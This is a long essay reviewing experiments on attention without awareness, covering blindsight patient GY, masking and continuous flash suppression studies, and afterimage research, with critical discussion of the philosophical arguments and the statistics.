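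Foley and Kentridge explain in *Type-2 Blindsight* that a stimulus with high contrast or a sudden onset can give patients some awareness in the blind field. One description was of "a black shadow against a black background", though patients often deny that the experience is visual. Researchers call this type-2 blindsight. They call it type 1 when patients report no awareness. Most patients show both types, depending on the stimulus.

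### Cues in the blind field

A remark GY made during a break in an earlier experiment led Robert Kentridge, Charles Heywood and Weiskrantz to test whether he could direct his attention within his blind field. They adapted Posner's cueing task and published the first results in 1999. GY heard a series of tones and guessed whether a circle had appeared with them on his blind side.

In one version, an arrow appeared briefly at the centre of gaze, where GY sees normally, and pointed to the circle's likely location. In another, the cue was in the blind field and consisted of two bars, a couple of degrees above and below where the circle would appear. GY sometimes became aware of the bars if they appeared abruptly. When they faded in and out, he was sure that he never did, and he remarked that for all he could tell there were no cues. Mole (2008) recounts in *Attention and Consciousness* that the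 cues made GY faster and more likely to guess correctly when the circle appeared at the cued place, whether or not he was aware of them.

Cues in the blind field could also direct GY's attention to a place away from the cue. This makes it unlikely that the cues merely increased activity in the part of the visual system that was about to process the circle.

Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz (2004), in *Spatial attention speeds discrimination without awareness in blindsight*, asked GY to judge a target's orientation instead of its presence, because in a detection task a cue might make him readier to guess "yes" about the cued place without helping him detect anything there. He answered faster when a cue had indicated where the target would be, and he was no less accurate. Neither a readiness to say "yes" nor a trade of accuracy for speed can explain that result.

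GY is only one person, but monkeys have shown a similar effect. *Informative Cues Facilitate Saccadic Localization in Blindsight Monkeys* tested two monkeys with damage to V1 on one side. An arrow helped them move their eyes faster and more accurately to targets on the affected side. The same animals had failed to report awareness of these targets in an earlier study.

### Attending to a place or to an object

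Mole accepts that GY directs his attention and that he is not conscious of the circle. He thinks that calling the effect "only priming" because GY was unaware would assume the point in dispute. Mole defends the claim that a person who attends to a thing is conscious of that thing, so a counterexample must show someone attending to a thing without being conscious of that same thing. He objects that GY attends to a place rather than to the circle, and that attending to the place helps him process whatever appears there.

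He compares this with finding the eye's blind spot. You close your right eye, look at a cross with your left, and move the page until a dot beside the cross disappears. You have to attend to the dot's location to notice it vanish, but you are not attending to the dot, because no information about it reaches your brain.

The comparison is imperfect because information about the circle does reach GY's brain, and attention helps him use it. *Attention to Unseen Objects* (Mole, 2014) discusses Koch and Tsuchiya's reply that the distinction between a place and the thing in it may be merely logical in such a case. Their reply is reasonable if any prioritised processing counts as attention, because GY's brain did prioritise information about the circle. Mole's objection works better against the stronger claim that GY selected the circle itself.

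If GY attends to a location in his blind field, he must be conscious of that location, or his attention to it is a counterexample to the claim that attention requires consciousness. Mole answers that the location belongs to the space in which GY experiences himself as situated, much as a person with closed eyes can attend to the space behind her head. This is plausible, but it is a weak sense of being conscious of something, and it is hard to see how attention to a place could ever count as unconscious by this standard.

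### Prinz's distinction

The philosopher Jesse Prinz holds that attention makes perceptual representations conscious, so he too needs to explain GY's performance. De Brigard and Prinz (2010) distinguish orienting to a region of space from "attentional modulation" of a representation, the process that makes perceptual information available to working memory. Normally, when a person orients to a place, attention then modulates the representation of whatever is visible there. On their account, GY only orients to the place, because without V1 on that side he cannot form a good representation of the object.

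They suggest three ways orienting alone could help him. It might lower the threshold at which neurons respond to a stimulus in that region, expand receptive fields there so that more neurons can respond, or prepare him to act towards that side.

The first suggestion nearly gives up the distinction. In the monkey recordings, attention to a stimulus's location changes how strongly neurons respond to the stimulus, and researchers treat this as attention modulating its representation. De Brigard and Prinz can insist that modulation occurs only if the information also becomes available to working memory. But then any unseen stimulus that fails to reach working memory will count as unattended, which makes attention without consciousness very hard to find. They themselves warn against definitions that settle the question in advance.

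### Masked colours in people with normal sight

In *Attended but unseen*, Kentridge, Nijboer and Heywood (2008) tested four people with normal vision to find out whether the effect depended on brain damage. An arrow pointed up or down, and then two pale discs, one red and one green, flashed above and below the centre of gaze. About 40 milliseconds later, a ring appeared around the place where each disc had been, masking the disc. Participants pressed a button to report the rings' colour.

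On the critical trials, both rings had the same colour, so attending to one instead of the other could not make the answer easier. Only one of the two discs matched that colour. If the arrow's direction affected response times, it must have done so by changing the influence of the discs. All four people responded faster when the arrow pointed to the matching disc. They had a reason to follow the arrow because four fifths of the trials had only one ring, and the arrow pointed to it on seven eighths of those trials.

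No participant mentioned the discs afterwards, even when the experimenters asked directly. When participants saw the display slowed down tenfold, they were astonished that the discs had been there for thousands of trials. To test whether they had glimpsed the discs and forgotten them, the experimenters showed the same people two sequences on each trial, only one of which contained discs, and asked which it was. None of them did better than chance in 1,400 trials. With that many trials, the 95% margin of error is about ±2.6 percentage points, which is compatible with a d-prime of at most about 0.1.

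The experiment shows that attention can change the effect of an unseen stimulus in people without brain damage. It doesn't answer Mole's objection, because the arrow directed attention to a place before the disc appeared there. De Brigard and Prinz make the same point, and add that this kind of masking may work by drawing attention from the disc to the ring.

### Attention spreading within unseen rectangles

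Norman, Heywood and Kentridge designed an experiment to separate attention to an object from attention to its location (*Object-Based Attention Without Awareness*, 2013). They used the fact that attention tends to shift more readily within an object than across its edge, which Robert Egly, Jon Driver and Robert Rafal had measured with visible rectangles in 1994. Attention to location cannot explain this difference when the distances are equal.

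To make the rectangles invisible, Norman and colleagues filled the screen with a grid of 22 by 22 small striped patches, leaving 16 gaps. Two blocks of 8 by 3 patches formed rectangles because their stripes ran at right angles to those of the background. Every 30 milliseconds, the vertical stripes became horizontal and the horizontal ones vertical. The rectangles always differed from the background, but people saw only flickering lines or crosses.

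A white disc appeared as a cue for 160 milliseconds in one of the gaps. A red or green disc followed, and the ten participants reported its colour. They were about 98% correct wherever the coloured disc appeared, but their response times differed.

| Position of the coloured disc | Share of trials | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Same place as the cue | 50% | 456.7 ms |
| Other end of the same rectangle | 25% | 482.9 ms |
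| Equally far away, in the other rectangle | 25% | 488.8 ms |

People were 5.9 milliseconds faster when the target was in the same rectangle as the cue. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10 milliseconds. Norman and colleagues note that effects with visible objects are often about this small. Most of the cue's benefit was spatial, since people gained another 26 milliseconds when the target appeared exactly where the cue had been.

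The researchers then told participants about the rectangles and asked them to say on each trial whether any were present, and how confident they were. Their average sensitivity was 0.01 on a measure equivalent to d-prime, which did not differ significantly from zero. People who scored slightly higher did not show a larger effect of the rectangles on response time. Norman and colleagues also tested whether people could sense that the cue and target were in the same rectangle, even without being able to detect the rectangle itself. Twenty other people could not tell same-rectangle trials from different-rectangle trials, but they again responded faster when the cue and target shared a rectangle (p = 0.037).

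In 2014 Mole wrote that this experiment shows his earlier claim to be false, although he still thought GY's case was inconclusive. Nothing visible distinguished the two kinds of trial, so the hidden edges must have determined where attention went. He saw no sense in denying that people attended to the rectangles. He also argued that the experiment counts against Prinz's account of attention, since there is no sign that information about the rectangles became available to working memory.

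The result answers Mole's version of the place-versus-object objection but does not rule out a narrower one. Norman and colleagues say they did not try to separate attention to an object from spatial attention that spreads within the object's borders. They measured responses to a visible disc, not how well the brain processed the rectangle. Someone who shares Prinz's view could say that the unseen edges guided attention without being attended to. An experiment could test this by checking whether cueing one rectangle makes its own properties, such as its orientation, influence a later response more strongly.

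### Whether blindsight is weak conscious vision

The other main objection is that GY may see more than he says. In Phillips and Block's *Debate on Unconscious Perception* (2016), the philosopher Ian Phillips argues that patients with blindsight may have faint experiences they don't report because they apply a strict criterion for saying "seen". He suggests that a patient might be this strict because he is underconfident, or because he still applies a standard that suited his vision before the injury or that suits his intact side. Phillips (2021) describes blindsight as "qualitatively degraded" conscious vision. If Phillips is right, the cues sped up GY's responses to things GY dimly experienced, and the case does not show a dissociation between attention and consciousness.

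The reports of shadows and pointing fingers fit this view, as does GY's occasional awareness of the abrupt bars. His confidence that he never noticed the fading bars counts against it, but only if his standard for noticing was reasonable. Foley and Kentridge describe earlier studies in which response bias could not fully explain the gap between performance and awareness for static stimuli, though it might for moving ones. A strict criterion therefore probably does not fully explain blindsight, but GY's denials alone cannot show that he was completely unaware of the targets in the cueing experiments.

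Michel and Lau (2021), in *Is blindsight possible under signal detection theory?*, reply that a criterion might be part of how the brain produces experience, not just how people choose to answer, so that signals below it are not experienced at all. A patient with a high criterion of this kind would be right to say that he saw nothing. They concede that some patients retain some awareness of some stimuli, but argue that a patient's awareness can be clearly worse than his visual sensitivity would predict. *Better methods won't achieve consensus* cites this exchange as one that improved measurements alone will not settle. That seems right, because both sides can accept the same hit and false-alarm rates and still disagree about what happens below the criterion.

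Another possible reply is that blindsight differs in kind from weak normal vision. Kentridge argues that blindsight relies on processing so unlike ordinary visual processing that any remaining experience is unlikely to be a faded version of normal sight. Phillips cites similar evidence for a different purpose. One study concluded that GY and another patient detected and located stimuli only by sharp edges in brightness and sudden changes. Phillips takes such findings to suggest that blindsight may not involve perception proper, which would represent objects as staying the same when conditions change. The findings also give some support to Mole's doubt about GY, since a person who registers only that something has happened at a certain place may have no representation of an object to attend to.

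Block answers Phillips mostly by choosing a different case. He finds blindsight less convincing than images hidden by continuous flash suppression, in which changing patterns shown to one eye keep an image in the other eye out of awareness. He argues that brain damage makes a patient's responses hard to interpret, whereas people with normal vision can insist for many seconds that they see nothing but the patterns. He grants that nobody can prove scientifically that any particular state is unconscious, but adds that nobody can prove in that way that a reader is conscious of the words on a page either. He thinks there can be good reasons for judging a state to be conscious or unconscious.

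The masked discs and unseen rectangles largely avoid the problem of the criterion, because people could not detect them even when asked to choose or to rate their confidence. But Phillips (2020) argues that when someone performs at chance, the hidden stimulus may affect only part of her visual system, without *her* perceiving anything. GY is less open to this objection, since he used information about the targets to give deliberate answers.

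How much this second problem matters for a claim about attention depends on what attention is. If attention is any prioritised processing, it does not matter whether the person perceives the rectangle. If attention has to be something the person does, as Jennings holds, its automatic spread through a rectangle may not qualify. GY and the people who were shown the masked discs deliberately followed an arrow, but it indicated only where to attend.

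## Attention to images hidden from sight

Patients like GY are rare, so most researchers studying attention to unseen things test people with normal sight and hide an image from them, usually by masking or continuous flash suppression.

### How to hide an image

Masking relies on timing, and Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene (2002) used a typical sequence in *Unconscious Masked Priming Depends on Temporal Attention*. Geometric shapes appeared for 71 milliseconds, then a digit for 29, more shapes for 71, and finally a target digit for 200. People saw the shapes and the target but not the first digit.

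Kentridge's experiment hid the coloured discs with metacontrast masking, in which the mask fits closely around the image's outline without covering it. Baier, Goller and Ansorge (2020), in *Awareness and Stimulus-Driven Spatial Attention as Independent Processes*, explain that this masking typically works best when the mask appears some tens of milliseconds after the image. People see the image better if the two appear together or the mask comes much later.

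Continuous flash suppression can hide an image for longer. Mirrors or special glasses show each eye a different picture. One eye, usually the dominant one, receives a patchwork of high-contrast shapes that changes about ten times a second. The other eye receives a steadier and usually fainter image in the same place. The person sees only the changing shapes, which can keep the image hidden for tens of seconds. With two still pictures of similar strength, perception would switch between the eyes every few seconds, an effect called binocular rivalry. Kanai, Tsuchiya and Verstraten (2006), in *The Scope and Limits of Top-Down Attention in Unconscious Visual Processing*, cite measurements in which flash suppression raised the contrast people needed to detect something by a factor of about 25, compared with 2.5 in ordinary rivalry.

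If the hidden image slowly gains contrast, it eventually breaks through. Many researchers have taken a fast breakthrough as a sign that the brain prioritised the image while it was hidden, but *A new 'CFS tracking' paradigm reveals uniform suppression depth* (2024) gives good reason to doubt this. Alais, Coorey and colleagues raised an image's contrast until people saw it, then lowered it until it vanished. Faces broke through at a lower contrast than scrambled pictures, but also stayed visible at a lower contrast. The gap between the two thresholds was 14.4 to 14.9 decibels for all five kinds of image, so faces were easier to see but no less deeply suppressed.

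*On the use of continuous flash suppression*, a review of the method, suggests that people probably attend less to an image once they can't see it, and that this may explain part of the drop in the brain's response to it. The review also separates the question of whether a hidden image can attract attention from the question of whether voluntary attention can change how the brain processes a hidden image.

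### Whether a hidden image can attract attention

Jiang and colleagues (2006) used flash suppression to hide an erotic picture on one side of the screen and a scrambled picture on the other. A small striped patch then appeared on one side, and participants judged which way it tilted. Live Science reported that the 40 participants did better when the patch appeared where an erotic picture had been. However, it also reported that a picture could attract or repel attention depending on the sex of the nude and the viewer's sexual orientation. Hidden pictures of nude women, for example, attracted heterosexual men's attention. According to Scientific American, gay men responded much as heterosexual women did, and bisexual women much as heterosexual men did.

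The effect disappeared when people could see the pictures, so occasional glimpses are unlikely to explain it. The researchers suggested that the visible pictures may have stayed on the screen too long, or that people may have avoided looking at nudes for social reasons. The result also left the experiment without a visible condition to confirm that the task could detect the attraction. Novák, Bártová and colleagues (2020), in *Attention Bias and Recognition of Sexual Images*, used a similar task with visible erotic pictures and found no significant attraction in 113 people. They concluded that the attraction is small or absent, or that the task is unreliable.

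*Gender Difference of Unconscious Attentional Bias in High Trait Anxiety Individuals* found a similar pattern. Hidden fearful faces attracted anxious women's attention and repelled anxious men's. There was no significant effect in less anxious people or when the faces were visible. Dividing participants by sex, orientation or anxiety leaves few people in each group and allows many comparisons. Jiang and colleagues had about ten people per group, which is too few to establish the pattern.

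Hidden pop-out is a simpler case because it should not depend on what the viewer finds attractive or frightening. In *Pop-Out Without Awareness*, Hsieh, Colas and Kanwisher (2011) hid a display in which one item differed from the rest. People then judged orientation more accurately at the odd item's location than at a control location. The advantage disappeared when they had to do a rapid visual task while the hidden display was on the screen. So even an item that stands out may attract attention only if the viewer has some to spare, as load theory predicts.

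Hsieh (2017) reported in *Behavioral Influences and Temporal Dynamics of Unconscious Salience Processing* that hidden odd items also changed the direction and timing of eye movements.

Electrical recordings from the scalp can show where attention went without a later test stimulus. When people attend to something on one side of a display, the signal at the back of the head becomes more negative on the opposite side, roughly 200 to 300 milliseconds after the display appears. Researchers call this difference the N2pc. Geoffrey Woodman and Steven Luck reported in 2003 that targets still produced an N2pc when masking often kept people from reporting them. In 2009 Ulrich Ansorge, Monika Kiss and Martin Eimer found that masked colour cues produced an N2pc only if they matched the colour people were looking for. Whether a hidden cue attracts attention thus seems to depend partly on the person's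 goals, as it does with visible cues.

Baier and colleagues tested whether attentional capture depends on visibility. People saw discs with a gap at one of two positions, followed by masks at intervals of up to 289 milliseconds. A line then pointed to the disc they had to report. They were more accurate when that disc had a unique colour than when a different disc did, and this advantage was about the same under strong and weak masking.

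This is useful evidence that capture does not need a clearly visible stimulus. But the researchers measured capture by how well people could see the disc, so the experiment does not clearly show attention without awareness. In their last experiment, a unique colour also raised people's ratings of their awareness of the disc. The comparison between strong and weak masking also depends on the scale, because a rise from 50% to 60% correct is a smaller gain in d-prime than a rise from 85% to 95%.

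Nearly all of this work shows attention going to the hidden item's *location*, so it is open to the objection Mole raised about GY. Norman and colleagues' experiment with hidden rectangles remains the best answer to that objection.

### Whether attention can change the effect of a hidden image

Naccache and colleagues asked people to say whether a visible target digit was larger or smaller than 5. A hidden digit, called the prime, appeared a tenth of a second before the target. People tended to answer faster when both digits were on the same side of 5. Psychologists had generally assumed that such priming was automatic. Naccache and colleagues suspected that it happened only because people were attending when the target was due, and so were also attending when the prime appeared. They tested this in three experiments, each with 12 people.

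| What helped people attend at the right moment | Priming with attention | Priming without it |
|---|---|---|
| The target always came at the same time | 19 ms | Not significant |
| A green square came about 0.6 seconds before the target | 13.5 ms | 0.7 ms |
| The word "early" or "late", correct on 80% of trials | 14.4 ms | 2.5 ms |

In the first experiment, the researchers compared trials that had identical timing and differed only in whether the other trials in the session had made the target's timing predictable.

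Priming was 16.4 milliseconds on the slower half of attended trials and only 3.8 on the faster half of unattended ones. This rules out the possibility that priming was weaker without attention because people responded more slowly, giving the prime's effect time to fade before they pressed the button. None of the 36 people reported seeing a prime. When the experimenters asked them to compare the primes with 5, they performed at chance, with an average d-prime slightly below zero in each experiment.

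In *Attentional Load Modulates Responses of Human Primary Visual Cortex to Invisible Stimuli*, Bahrami, Lavie and Rees (2007) object that attention might still have acted on the link between a digit and a button press, not on the processing of the digit itself. Naccache and colleagues had partly addressed this objection by comparing primes identical to the target with primes that were different digits but called for the same button. Identical primes gave an extra benefit of 7.6 milliseconds, which also disappeared without attention. This suggests that attention acted before the response stage, though the benefit was only just significant.

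Bahrami and colleagues measured the brain's response to hidden images directly instead of relying on button presses. Seven people watched a stream of coloured letters at the centre of the screen while flash suppression hid drawings of tools in two of the four corners. They looked for any T in the easy task, and for a white N or a blue Z in the hard task. V1 responded significantly less to the hidden drawings during the hard task. At the end of each 20-second block, people guessed which corners had contained the drawings, and they were at chance in both tasks. Spare attention had apparently reached the drawings during the easy task without making them visible.

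Kanai and colleagues compared spatial and feature-based attention using the tilt aftereffect. After someone looks at stripes tilted to the left, upright stripes seem to tilt to the right. Hidden stripes produce a weaker version of this aftereffect. The researchers varied spatial attention by having people count Xs in a stream of letters, either at the location of the stripes they would be tested on or on the other side. They varied feature-based attention by having people attend to visible stripes elsewhere that had either the same tilt as the hidden ones or the opposite tilt. The table gives the size of the aftereffect in two of their experiments.

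| Kind of attention | Stripes | Attending to the same place or tilt | Attending to the other place or tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Visible | 2.23° | 1.48° |
| Spatial | Hidden | 0.96° | 0.99° |
| Feature-based | Visible | 5.00° | 3.99° |
| Feature-based | Hidden | 3.19° | 2.18° |

Spatial attention made the aftereffect of visible stripes about 50% larger. It did not increase the aftereffect of hidden stripes at all, though the same proportional increase would have taken it from 0.99° to about 1.5°. The test statistic implies a margin of error of roughly 0.2°, so the lack of an increase is informative even with only four observers. Feature-based attention added a full degree to the aftereffect whether or not people could see the stripes.

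A possible explanation is that attending to the *place* also meant attending to the mask, because the letters people were counting also hid the stripes. In terms of biased competition, this gave the stripes no advantage over the mask. Attending to a tilt could favour the stripes, since the mask did not share that tilt.

The feature-based result has its own weakness, because attending to tilted stripes elsewhere might bias people's judgements of the test stripes even with nothing hidden. When Kanai and colleagues removed the hidden stripes, the difference between attending to left and right tilt was 0.26°, compared with 0.81° when the stripes were present. The smaller difference was not significant, but with eight people its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2° to 0.7°, so bias could explain a large part of the effect.

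Hung, Wu and Shimojo (2020), in *Task-induced attention load guides and gates unconscious semantic interference*, extended the question to the meaning of hidden words. Flash suppression hid a colour word such as "blue", and people then named either a visible colour word or, in a harder task, the colour of its letters. In one experiment, a hidden word that differed from the visible one slowed word-naming by 4.7%. In the harder task there was no significant slowing overall, but slowing did appear in the last quarter of the trials, when practice had made the task easier.

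Each experiment had 20 people, and the key results of the first four were only just significant, with p-values of about 0.03 or 0.04. If each test had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, about three quarters of the significant results should have had p-values below 0.01, but none of these four did. Results like these are more likely when samples are too small for the effect or when researchers have tried several analyses. Hung and colleagues analysed the last quarter of the trials only after the full data had shown no effect, though they found the same pattern in a later experiment.

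### Two recent null results

Some researchers have proposed that inattention helps people process hidden images, because attending to an image's location strengthens the suppression. This idea came from a study where brain responses suggested that people processed the meaning of hidden words only when attending elsewhere. Handschack, Rothkirch and colleagues tested the idea with digits in *No effect of attentional modulation by spatial cueing* (2023). An arrow cued people to attend to the left or right. A digit then appeared on one side and a letter on the other for 200 milliseconds, both hidden by flash suppression. People compared a visible digit with 5.

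The 25 people analysed responded faster when the hidden digit was on the same side of 5 as the target, by 10 milliseconds when the digit was at the attended place and by 7 milliseconds when it was at the unattended place. Neither the overall priming nor the effect of attention on it was statistically significant. The researchers calculated the difference in priming as −4 milliseconds (95% confidence interval −26 to 19). This does not support the idea that inattention increases priming, but the interval is so wide that attention could have increased priming by as much as it did in Naccache and colleagues' experiments.

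Two other results make this a weak test. Even visible digits did not produce normal priming. People responded 16 to 19 milliseconds *slower*, rather than faster, when the digit and the target were both above 5 or both below it. In a control experiment, people also identified the digits about equally well at the attended and unattended places, so the arrow may not have shifted attention very much.

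In *Pupillary responses to invisible brightness escape from attentional modulation*, Yang and Liao (2026) measured pupil size, which shrinks in bright light and also when a person attends to something bright. In their first experiment, 17 people viewed a bright or dark striped patch for two seconds, and flash suppression hid the patch on most trials. When it was hidden, pupils were still larger for dark patches than for bright ones, but the difference was only about a twelfth of that for visible patches (0.12 against 1.39 standard deviations). Attending to the patch's brightness instead of its tilt did not change this difference. The Bayes factor was about 29, meaning the data were about 29 times more probable under a model without an effect of attention than under one with it. But attention made no difference with visible patches either, so the result cannot show that the effect of attention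 depends on awareness.

In the second, more relevant experiment, a bright patch and a dark patch appeared side by side, and 12 people counted Ts in a stream of letters over one of them. When the patches were visible, pupils were 0.46 standard deviations larger if the letters were on the dark patch than on the bright one. When the patches were hidden, the difference was 0.03, which was not significant, and the Bayes factor for no effect was about 18. Yang and Liao conclude that spatial attention can alter the pupil's response to brightness only if the person is aware of the stimulus.

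The Bayes factor makes this evidence look stronger than it is. If attention changes hidden and visible signals in the same proportion, and hiding the patches cut their signal to a twelfth, as in the first experiment, attention should have produced a difference of about 0.46/12, or 0.04. Yang and Liao found 0.03. Their calculation compared no effect with a model that allowed a wide range of effects, most of them much larger than 0.04. When the two values are compared directly, a difference of 0.04 fits the data slightly better than no difference, by less than 2 to 1. The experiment rules out a large effect of attention on hidden brightness, but not the small one that a weak signal would allow.

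Yang and Liao mention two further limits. The letters were shown to the same eye as the mask, which may have kept attention on the mask, as in Kanai and colleagues' spatial experiments. People's gaze also drifted towards the letters, which may explain part of the effect with visible patches.

### When "invisible" images are partly visible

A different problem with positive findings is that occasional glimpses of the hidden image could produce them. Suppose people glimpse the image on one trial in ten, and each glimpse speeds their response by 100 milliseconds. The average effect would be 10 milliseconds, about the size of many priming effects, even if the image had no effect on the other trials. Their accuracy in a two-choice test would be 55%, which a test with 64 trials would distinguish from guessing only about one time in ten. Bahrami and colleagues' participants made between 64 and 96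 guesses each, so their individual scores are weak evidence that nobody saw anything, though the group as a whole was also at chance.

People also have to be tested on the property that matters for priming. In Handschack and colleagues' study, that property was whether a hidden digit was larger than 5. People were 62% correct about this, but only 53% correct about whether a hidden item was tilted. Naccache and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the judgement that the prime could influence.

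Many researchers deal with partial visibility by measuring it and excluding anyone who scores above chance. This helps less than it seems to, because a low score can reflect bad luck as well as failure to see the images. If a group's true accuracies average 55%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, those who score exactly 50% on a 64-trial test have an average true accuracy of about 53%. On a second test, they would on average score above chance, an effect called regression to the mean.

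Yang and Liao excluded 5 of their 17 participants from the second experiment for scoring above chance, leaving a smaller sample of 12. Each person had made about 150 usable guesses, so someone with a true accuracy of 55% would have avoided exclusion about three times in four. Some of the remaining participants may therefore have partly seen the images, but this would tend to create an effect of attention, so it cannot explain why Yang and Liao found none.

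Handschack and colleagues set the contrast of the hidden items for each person before the main experiment, to avoid selecting people afterwards. This avoids regression to the mean, but their 62% score shows that it does not guarantee invisibility. Baier and colleagues used, in part, another method, which keeps everyone in the analysis and estimates the effect for a person with no ability to see the stimulus. But random error in the visibility scores flattens the fitted line and can leave an apparent effect at zero visibility when there is none. The safest approach is to give a long visibility test that matches the main task, and to check whether people who saw more also show a larger effect.

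### Which effects look firm

The best-supported finding is that attention in time affects masked priming. Naccache and colleagues found this effect using three ways of directing attention and a well-matched visibility test. *The time course of temporal attention effects on non-conscious prime processing* reports that a tone that helped people attend to the target also increased priming, regardless of how visible the prime was. However, these cues directed attention to a moment, not to the prime itself, just as spatial cues direct it to a place.

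Hidden items that stand out, or that match what a person is looking for, also seem to capture attention. The effect appears in accuracy, eye movements and the N2pc, and with both masking and flash suppression. An effect of load on hidden images is plausible and fits the loss of hidden pop-out during a second task, but the direct evidence from V1 comes from seven people. Confirming feature-based attention to hidden stripes would require a larger study that can rule out response bias. It is much less certain that hidden erotic pictures attract attention or that the meaning of hidden words causes interference.

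It is still unclear whether *spatial* attention can strengthen an image hidden by flash suppression. Yang and Liao cite experiments in which it increased adaptation to hidden patterns and facial expressions, contrary to what Kanai and colleagues found. An experiment could test this by using an arrow at the centre of gaze to direct attention to the image's location, without giving people a task on the mask. It would need enough trials to detect an effect that shrinks in proportion to the weakened signal, and a visible image with contrast low enough to give an equally weak signal. If attention strengthened the faint visible image but not the hidden one, the difference would be hard to explain by signal strength alone.

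## Afterimages: do attention and awareness have opposite effects?

In 2010 van Boxtel, Tsuchiya and Koch tried to separate attention from awareness in a different way, by varying each independently and measuring its effect on how long an afterimage lasted. Attending to a picture shortened its afterimage, and seeing the picture lengthened it. If that is right, attention and awareness can hardly be a single process. *Consciousness and attention*, which the same researchers published that year, ranks the afterimage studies among the most striking evidence that the two have distinct neural mechanisms. But a larger replication in 2017 found that attention lengthened afterimages too.

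### How an afterimage forms

Someone who stares at a dark green patch and then looks at a plain surface sees a light, reddish patch (Hofstoetter et al., 2004). This is a negative afterimage, in which the colours and light and dark are reversed. The usual explanation is adaptation, a change in how neurons respond after long exposure to a stimulus. The neurons that signal green become less responsive, so the response to a neutral surface shifts towards red. Researchers call the picture that causes the adaptation the adaptor.

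Scientists long thought this adaptation happened in the retina, partly because an afterimage formed through one eye does not transfer to the other. In mammals no nerve fibres run from the brain back to the retina, so neither attention nor awareness could affect a purely retinal afterimage. But the cortex seems to contribute too. Zeki, Cheadle and colleagues (2017) found in *The Constancy of Colored After-Images* that the colour of a patch's afterimage depends on how the light from the patch compares with the light from its surroundings. They propose that the brain works out the colours of a scene before those of the afterimage.

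If the cortex is involved in producing afterimages, attention should strengthen them, because attention makes neurons respond more and a stronger response should produce more adaptation. However, early experiments suggested that attention weakens afterimages.

### Attending to the adaptor and attending to the afterimage

Isaac Newton wrote in 1691 that he could bring back a fading afterimage of the sun by concentrating on it. In 1903, Hyslop reported that an afterimage usually faded soon after he turned his attention to it. *Effects of voluntary attention on structured afterimages* (Lou, 2001) supports Hyslop's observation. Twenty-six students stared for 30 seconds at two overlapping triangles, one green and one orange, which left pink and blue afterimages. They then attended to one triangle in the afterimage and pressed a key when either disappeared. The attended triangle disappeared first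 in 91% of cases when it was pink and 69% when it was blue. Lou told some students to expect attention to preserve the image and others to expect the reverse, but this made no significant difference.

This experiment did not test whether attending to an adaptor weakens its afterimage, though researchers often cite it as evidence for that effect. Lou told the students to disregard the triangles during the 30 seconds of adaptation, and noted that there was no evidence that attending to one triangle then would affect the initial strength of its afterimage. The result is closer to Troxler fading, in which a steady object away from the centre of gaze fades from view, and does so faster when people attend to it.

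Satoru Suzuki and Marcia Grabowecky reported in 2003 that attending to the adaptor during adaptation weakened its afterimage. In one of their tasks, people monitored a stream of digits at the centre of gaze, which drew attention away from the adaptor. By 2008, at least two other teams had found effects in the same direction.

### Hiding the adaptor

The evidence on awareness came from flash suppression. Tsuchiya and Koch (2005), in *Continuous flash suppression reduces negative afterimages*, showed one eye three striped patches that turned on and off every two seconds. In the other eye, flashing patterns appeared at the same time as the first patch and hid it. At the second patch's location, the patterns appeared only while the patch was off, so it stayed visible. The third patch had no patterns. After 30 seconds, six people rated the first two afterimages against the third, which was set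 at 10.

The average rating was 11.1 for the second patch and 5.9 for the hidden one, which is 47% lower. Because the second patch's afterimage was not weakened, the flashes alone cannot have weakened the hidden patch's afterimage. The size of the reduction is much less certain, since the 95% confidence interval for the hidden patch runs from about 2 to 10. In a later experiment with five people, a hidden patch with a contrast of 60% left an afterimage as strong as that of a visible patch with a contrast of 43%. By that measure, hiding the patch reduced its effective contrast by a little over a quarter.

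Tsuchiya and Koch then tested whether awareness itself made the difference. Across 15 combinations of contrast and stripe width, the more reliably flash suppression hid the adaptor, the more often people judged its afterimage the weaker one. But these combinations also differed in the strength of the adaptor and the patterns, so they compared trials with identical stimuli in which people happened to see the adaptor for longer or shorter periods. The afterimage was no stronger when people had seen the adaptor for longer.

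They had to run this comparison with weaker suppression, because strong suppression left too few trials on which anyone saw the adaptor. The average afterimage did not weaken at all under weaker suppression, which makes the null result less impressive but still informative. If the 17 points of contrast lost under strong suppression came from not seeing the adaptor for five seconds, the matching contrast should have risen by about 3.5 points for each second of visibility. It fell by 2.9 points instead, and the confidence interval implied by the reported test, roughly −8 to +2, excludes the expected rise.

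Other ways of hiding an adaptor raise the same doubt. In motion-induced blindness, which Hofstoetter and colleagues used, a conspicuous still object vanishes from time to time when moving dots surround it. Tsuchiya and Koch report that in earlier studies, neither this illusion nor ordinary binocular rivalry reduced the duration or strength of afterimages. They suggest that both methods hide the adaptor too intermittently, but an equally good explanation is that strong signals from one eye inhibit signals from the other, and that this inhibition weakens the afterimage whether or not the person sees the adaptor. Tsuchiya and Koch conclude that the adaptor's visibility is only indirectly related to the afterimage.

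### Varying attention and visibility together

Hiding a picture might also draw attention away from it, and that loss of attention could be what weakens the afterimage. *Withdrawing attention enhances the intensity of afterimages* (Tsuchiya, 2005) tested this with a 2 by 2 design. Flash suppression hid a striped adaptor on some trials but not others. In half the conditions, people also had to count the 4s in a stream of digits at the centre of gaze. The digits sped up after each correct answer and slowed after each mistake, which held accuracy at about 79%. To measure the afterimage, people compared it with a real striped patch that faded at a similar rate.

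Hiding the adaptor weakened the afterimage, and counting digits strengthened it slightly. The two effects did not interact, so attention seemed to make about the same difference whether or not people saw the adaptor. Tsuchiya concluded that a loss of attention could not explain why flash suppression weakened afterimages, because losing attention made them stronger.

Only five people took part, including Tsuchiya. The overall effect of attention was barely significant (p = 0.04), but a comparison of each person's own scores was not significant for either the visible adaptor (p = 0.11) or the hidden one (p = 0.09).

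Van Boxtel, Tsuchiya and Koch used the same factorial logic in their 2010 experiment, measuring how long the afterimage lasted. They compared visible and invisible gratings under high and low attention, and corrected for any effect that changing one factor had on the other. An earlier comparison between separate studies could not have settled the question, because the studies used different adaptors and tasks.

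| | Attention on the grating | Attention elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Grating visible** | Shorter than with attention elsewhere | Longest afterimage |
| **Grating hidden** | Shortest afterimage | Longer than with attention on the grating |

### A replication with the opposite result for attention

*Re-examining the influence of attention and consciousness on visual afterimage duration* (2017) used the same paradigm with more trials and more participants. Afterimages again lasted longer when people had been aware of the adaptor, but this time attending to the adaptor also lengthened them.

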